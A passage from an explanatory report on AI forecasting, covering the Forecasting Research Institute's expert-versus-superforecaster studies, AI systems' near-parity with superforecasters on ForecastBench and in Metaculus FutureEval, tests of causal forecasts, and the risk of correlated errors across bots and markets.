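The format may have contributed too. In comments on the Institute's announcement, participants complained of hastily written notes, anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But the later adversarial collaboration used a small group and video calls, and the sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on it, moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group moved from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Both groups could summarise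 the other side's case well, so misunderstanding is not the main explanation.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that scoring people on how well they predict each other's forecasts would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only modestly, and only one to five years ahead. More XPT questions resolve in 2030, including ones on employment in rich countries and US spending on computing research. Researchers will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views of the long run from those who did well over two or three.

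## AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that settle within months. They are also quick and cheap, so a planner can ask them far more questions than a human panel would answer. How useful they are for forecasting AI's own effects depends on whether they are as accurate on less familiar questions.

### From question to probability

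Most AI forecasters consist of a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a program that guides it through the research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI. The system splits a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent documents and discards irrelevant or outdated ones. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final figure.

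The instructions for each forecast can be simple. Metaculus tells its own bots to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that would lead to "no" and one that would lead to "yes". It also tells them that the world usually changes slowly.

Suppose five runs of an AI system give 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 40%, with a median of 15%. If the system's past forecasts were too close to 50%, its developers can correct for this by raising the odds to a power, as in extremising, but with the power estimated from settled questions. A power of 1.3 would lower the median from 15% to 9.5%.

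Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch for the probability that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave 7%, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question. The agreement between the three forecasts is reassuring, but nobody can check them until 2040.

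### Why past questions make poor tests

Developers like to test their systems on questions that have already resolved, because they get a score at once. But a model may have learned the outcome in training, and a search may return a page that was updated after the event. Even a few such leaks could put a system ahead of a better forecaster. If a system would have a Brier score of 0.12 without leaks, finding the answer to one question in ten would improve its score to about 0.108.

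Live tests ask about events that have not happened yet, so AI systems cannot have seen the outcomes. These tests take months. Systems can also still copy other people's forecasts, so Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from them.

### Parity on ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's live test, has 500 questions. Half come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026 the institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41 for the leading system, Cassi's, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also became the first from a named company to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

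ForecastBench converts Brier scores, adjusted for difficulty, into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier). These are the values that Harford gave in October, with the Brier scores they imply:

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | Over 61 | About 0.15 |
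| 50% on every question | 50 | 0.25 |

The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the superforecasters answered different questions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone, although they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Participants also see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 of these forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the due date, and none was demonstrably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The due-date price is a demanding standard because it is more recent than the one participants saw. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it.

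ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the research tools of specialised systems, relied almost entirely on the market price. They scored 51.5 on the index without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

### The dispute over "bullish"

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the LEAP panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033.

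Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many superforecasters had chosen an early date because they thought the test favoured AI. They pointed to the fixed human baseline, the many questions that depend on looking up data, and the number of AI entries, one of which might eventually win by chance. The objection is fair, since an AI system could beat the benchmark without being a better forecaster in general. But the summary had also said that the milestone's significance was debated.

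Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial reason to play down cheap competitors. Readers can still check its criticisms of the test, and the Institute accepts the main one, about the age of the human forecasts.

### Bots against professionals

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). A year earlier, the best AI system had finished eighth. The contest is limited as a test of forecasting skill. Metaculus engineer Ben Wilson warned that the 2025 contest had only 60 questions and mostly amateur contestants (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares the results to exhibition matches, despite working with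 Preseen, whose bots compete in the contests.

Metaculus's FutureEval series is a better test because ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions and combines their forecasts, then does the same for the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season:

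| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The points come from the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability, such as 61% instead of 50%, so a lead of 0.26 points is negligible.

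The professionals and the bots could still differ somewhat. On the 99 questions they shared in spring, the confidence interval ran from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. Individual professionals also did better against the bots than their team's narrow lead suggests. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Parity between AI and trained people is consistent with that prediction. Live tests over the next year or two should show whether AI stops at the human level.

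### Conditional and causal questions

The questions in these tests are mostly about whether something will happen, while planners often want to know what would happen if they acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The Institute is preparing a new test.

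Conditional prices do not measure causal effects, but AI could help estimate them. In the earlier example of a law restricting automation, high unemployment was more likely with the law only because Congress tended to pass it when AI was already displacing workers quickly. An AI forecaster could estimate the chance of high unemployment separately for fast and slow displacement. It should find 50% in the fast case and 10% in the slow case, with or without the law, and conclude that the law has no effect on unemployment.

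Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a human panel but not for an AI system. The method still fails if it omits an important factor. To test causal forecasts, researchers at the Institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. The models had no internet access, and their stated training cut-offs were before the results came out.

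The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Predicting the average effect in the other papers would have given an error of 0.082. On a school test with a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors are about 0.8 and 1.2 points. Five of the six models in the study were well calibrated, with 80% ranges that contained the result 75–83% of the time.

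This is good evidence that AI can forecast some causal effects. But no human forecasters predicted the same results, so it does not show that AI beats economists. The sample also favours studies with detailed plans, whose results may be easier to predict. AI's effect on national employment is a harder question, because there is no second economy without AI to compare against.

### Long-range questions and AI progress

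No live test of AI forecasters has run long enough to score their forecasts for 2040. Alexander asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, concluded that the question was probably too different from those the systems had forecast well. That may be right, but people can use the same argument to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

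There also seems to be no large test of AI forecasters on questions about AI progress. FutureEval includes questions about AI, but the spring analysis gives no separate score for those questions. One of them was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March, which has little bearing on what AI can do.

The scattered evidence on forecasts of AI progress is not encouraging. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, and one won. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) cites Nate Silver's prediction that AI would take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters. The economist Tyler Cowen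 had predicted one or two years, which proved much closer.

In an earlier FutureEval season, the bots did far better than the professionals on one question about how highly AI systems would rank in a Metaculus contest. According to Metaculus, the professionals gave the actual outcome a 0.7% probability, while the bots gave it 81%. The professionals knew that two of the bots then ranked 277th and 299th. The bots had not found those rankings and based their forecasts on general optimism about AI.

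Being right for that reason is weak evidence of skill, and one surprise can affect a whole season's results. The bots gained 100 × ln(0.81/0.007), or 475 points, which moves an average over 100 questions by almost five points.

### The same models, the same mistakes

Asking an AI system the same question many times adds little information. Vivalt found that forecasts from repeated runs of the same request had an average correlation of about 97%. If the *errors* of ten runs have a correlation of 0.9, the runs are equivalent to only 1.1 independent forecasts. Ten systems from different companies would be equivalent to 1.8 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

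Different companies' systems often rely on the same few models and sources. In spring, the 12 best of Metaculus's own bots ran on models from four developers but all used the same news service, so they could all go wrong if it missed an article. Alexander's 7% and 8.8% may therefore be closer to one independent forecast than to two.

Combining bots helped only up to a point. In spring, the best bot trailed the professionals by 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten bots trailed by about two points. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.1 points. This larger gap is at least partly due to weaker bots, so it does not measure how much the bots' errors overlap. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies beside those of experts and Metaculus, which should eventually show how often the three are wrong on the same questions.

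Markets may stop being an independent check too. AI systems already trade on Kalshi and use market prices as evidence. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". If a price is 20 percentage points too high and an AI forecaster gives it 80% of the weight, the forecast will be 16 points too high even if the forecaster's own research is perfect. A planner who compared the forecast with the price would see close agreement even though both were wrong.

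A model may also be biased when it forecasts the future of the company that made it. The best of Metaculus's own bots in spring ran on an OpenAI model, and the questions covered OpenAI's stock-market filing. Training could make a model too favourable to its maker or too cautious about it, and a flattering forecast could attract customers and investors. There is no good evidence yet on whether models have this bias. Researchers could test for it by giving the same questions to models from rival companies and checking whether each model's errors favour its maker.

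### What people still add

Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on US interest-rate decisions, and that the AI system has only matched it. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters kept their forecast of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system fell below 90%. Good Judgment chose that example, but Karvetski's larger comparison, also from Good Judgment, supports the claim that superforecasters beat the market.

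People also catch mistakes. De Neufville reports that AI forecasters cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes too confident. But Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts assigned much higher probabilities than superforecasters did to the four AI results that came about, which is a reason to keep consulting specialists where AI forecasters have no record.

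Even if people are no more accurate than AI systems, their forecasts are useful when they make different mistakes from the AI. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging them cuts the squared error by 25%. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging cuts it by only 5%. People who copy an AI system's answer before forming their own view would lose most of that benefit.

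Harford points out that making forecasts also changes the people who make them. Planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think through possible futures, and Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. An organisation that relies solely on an AI system for its forecasts gets neither benefit.
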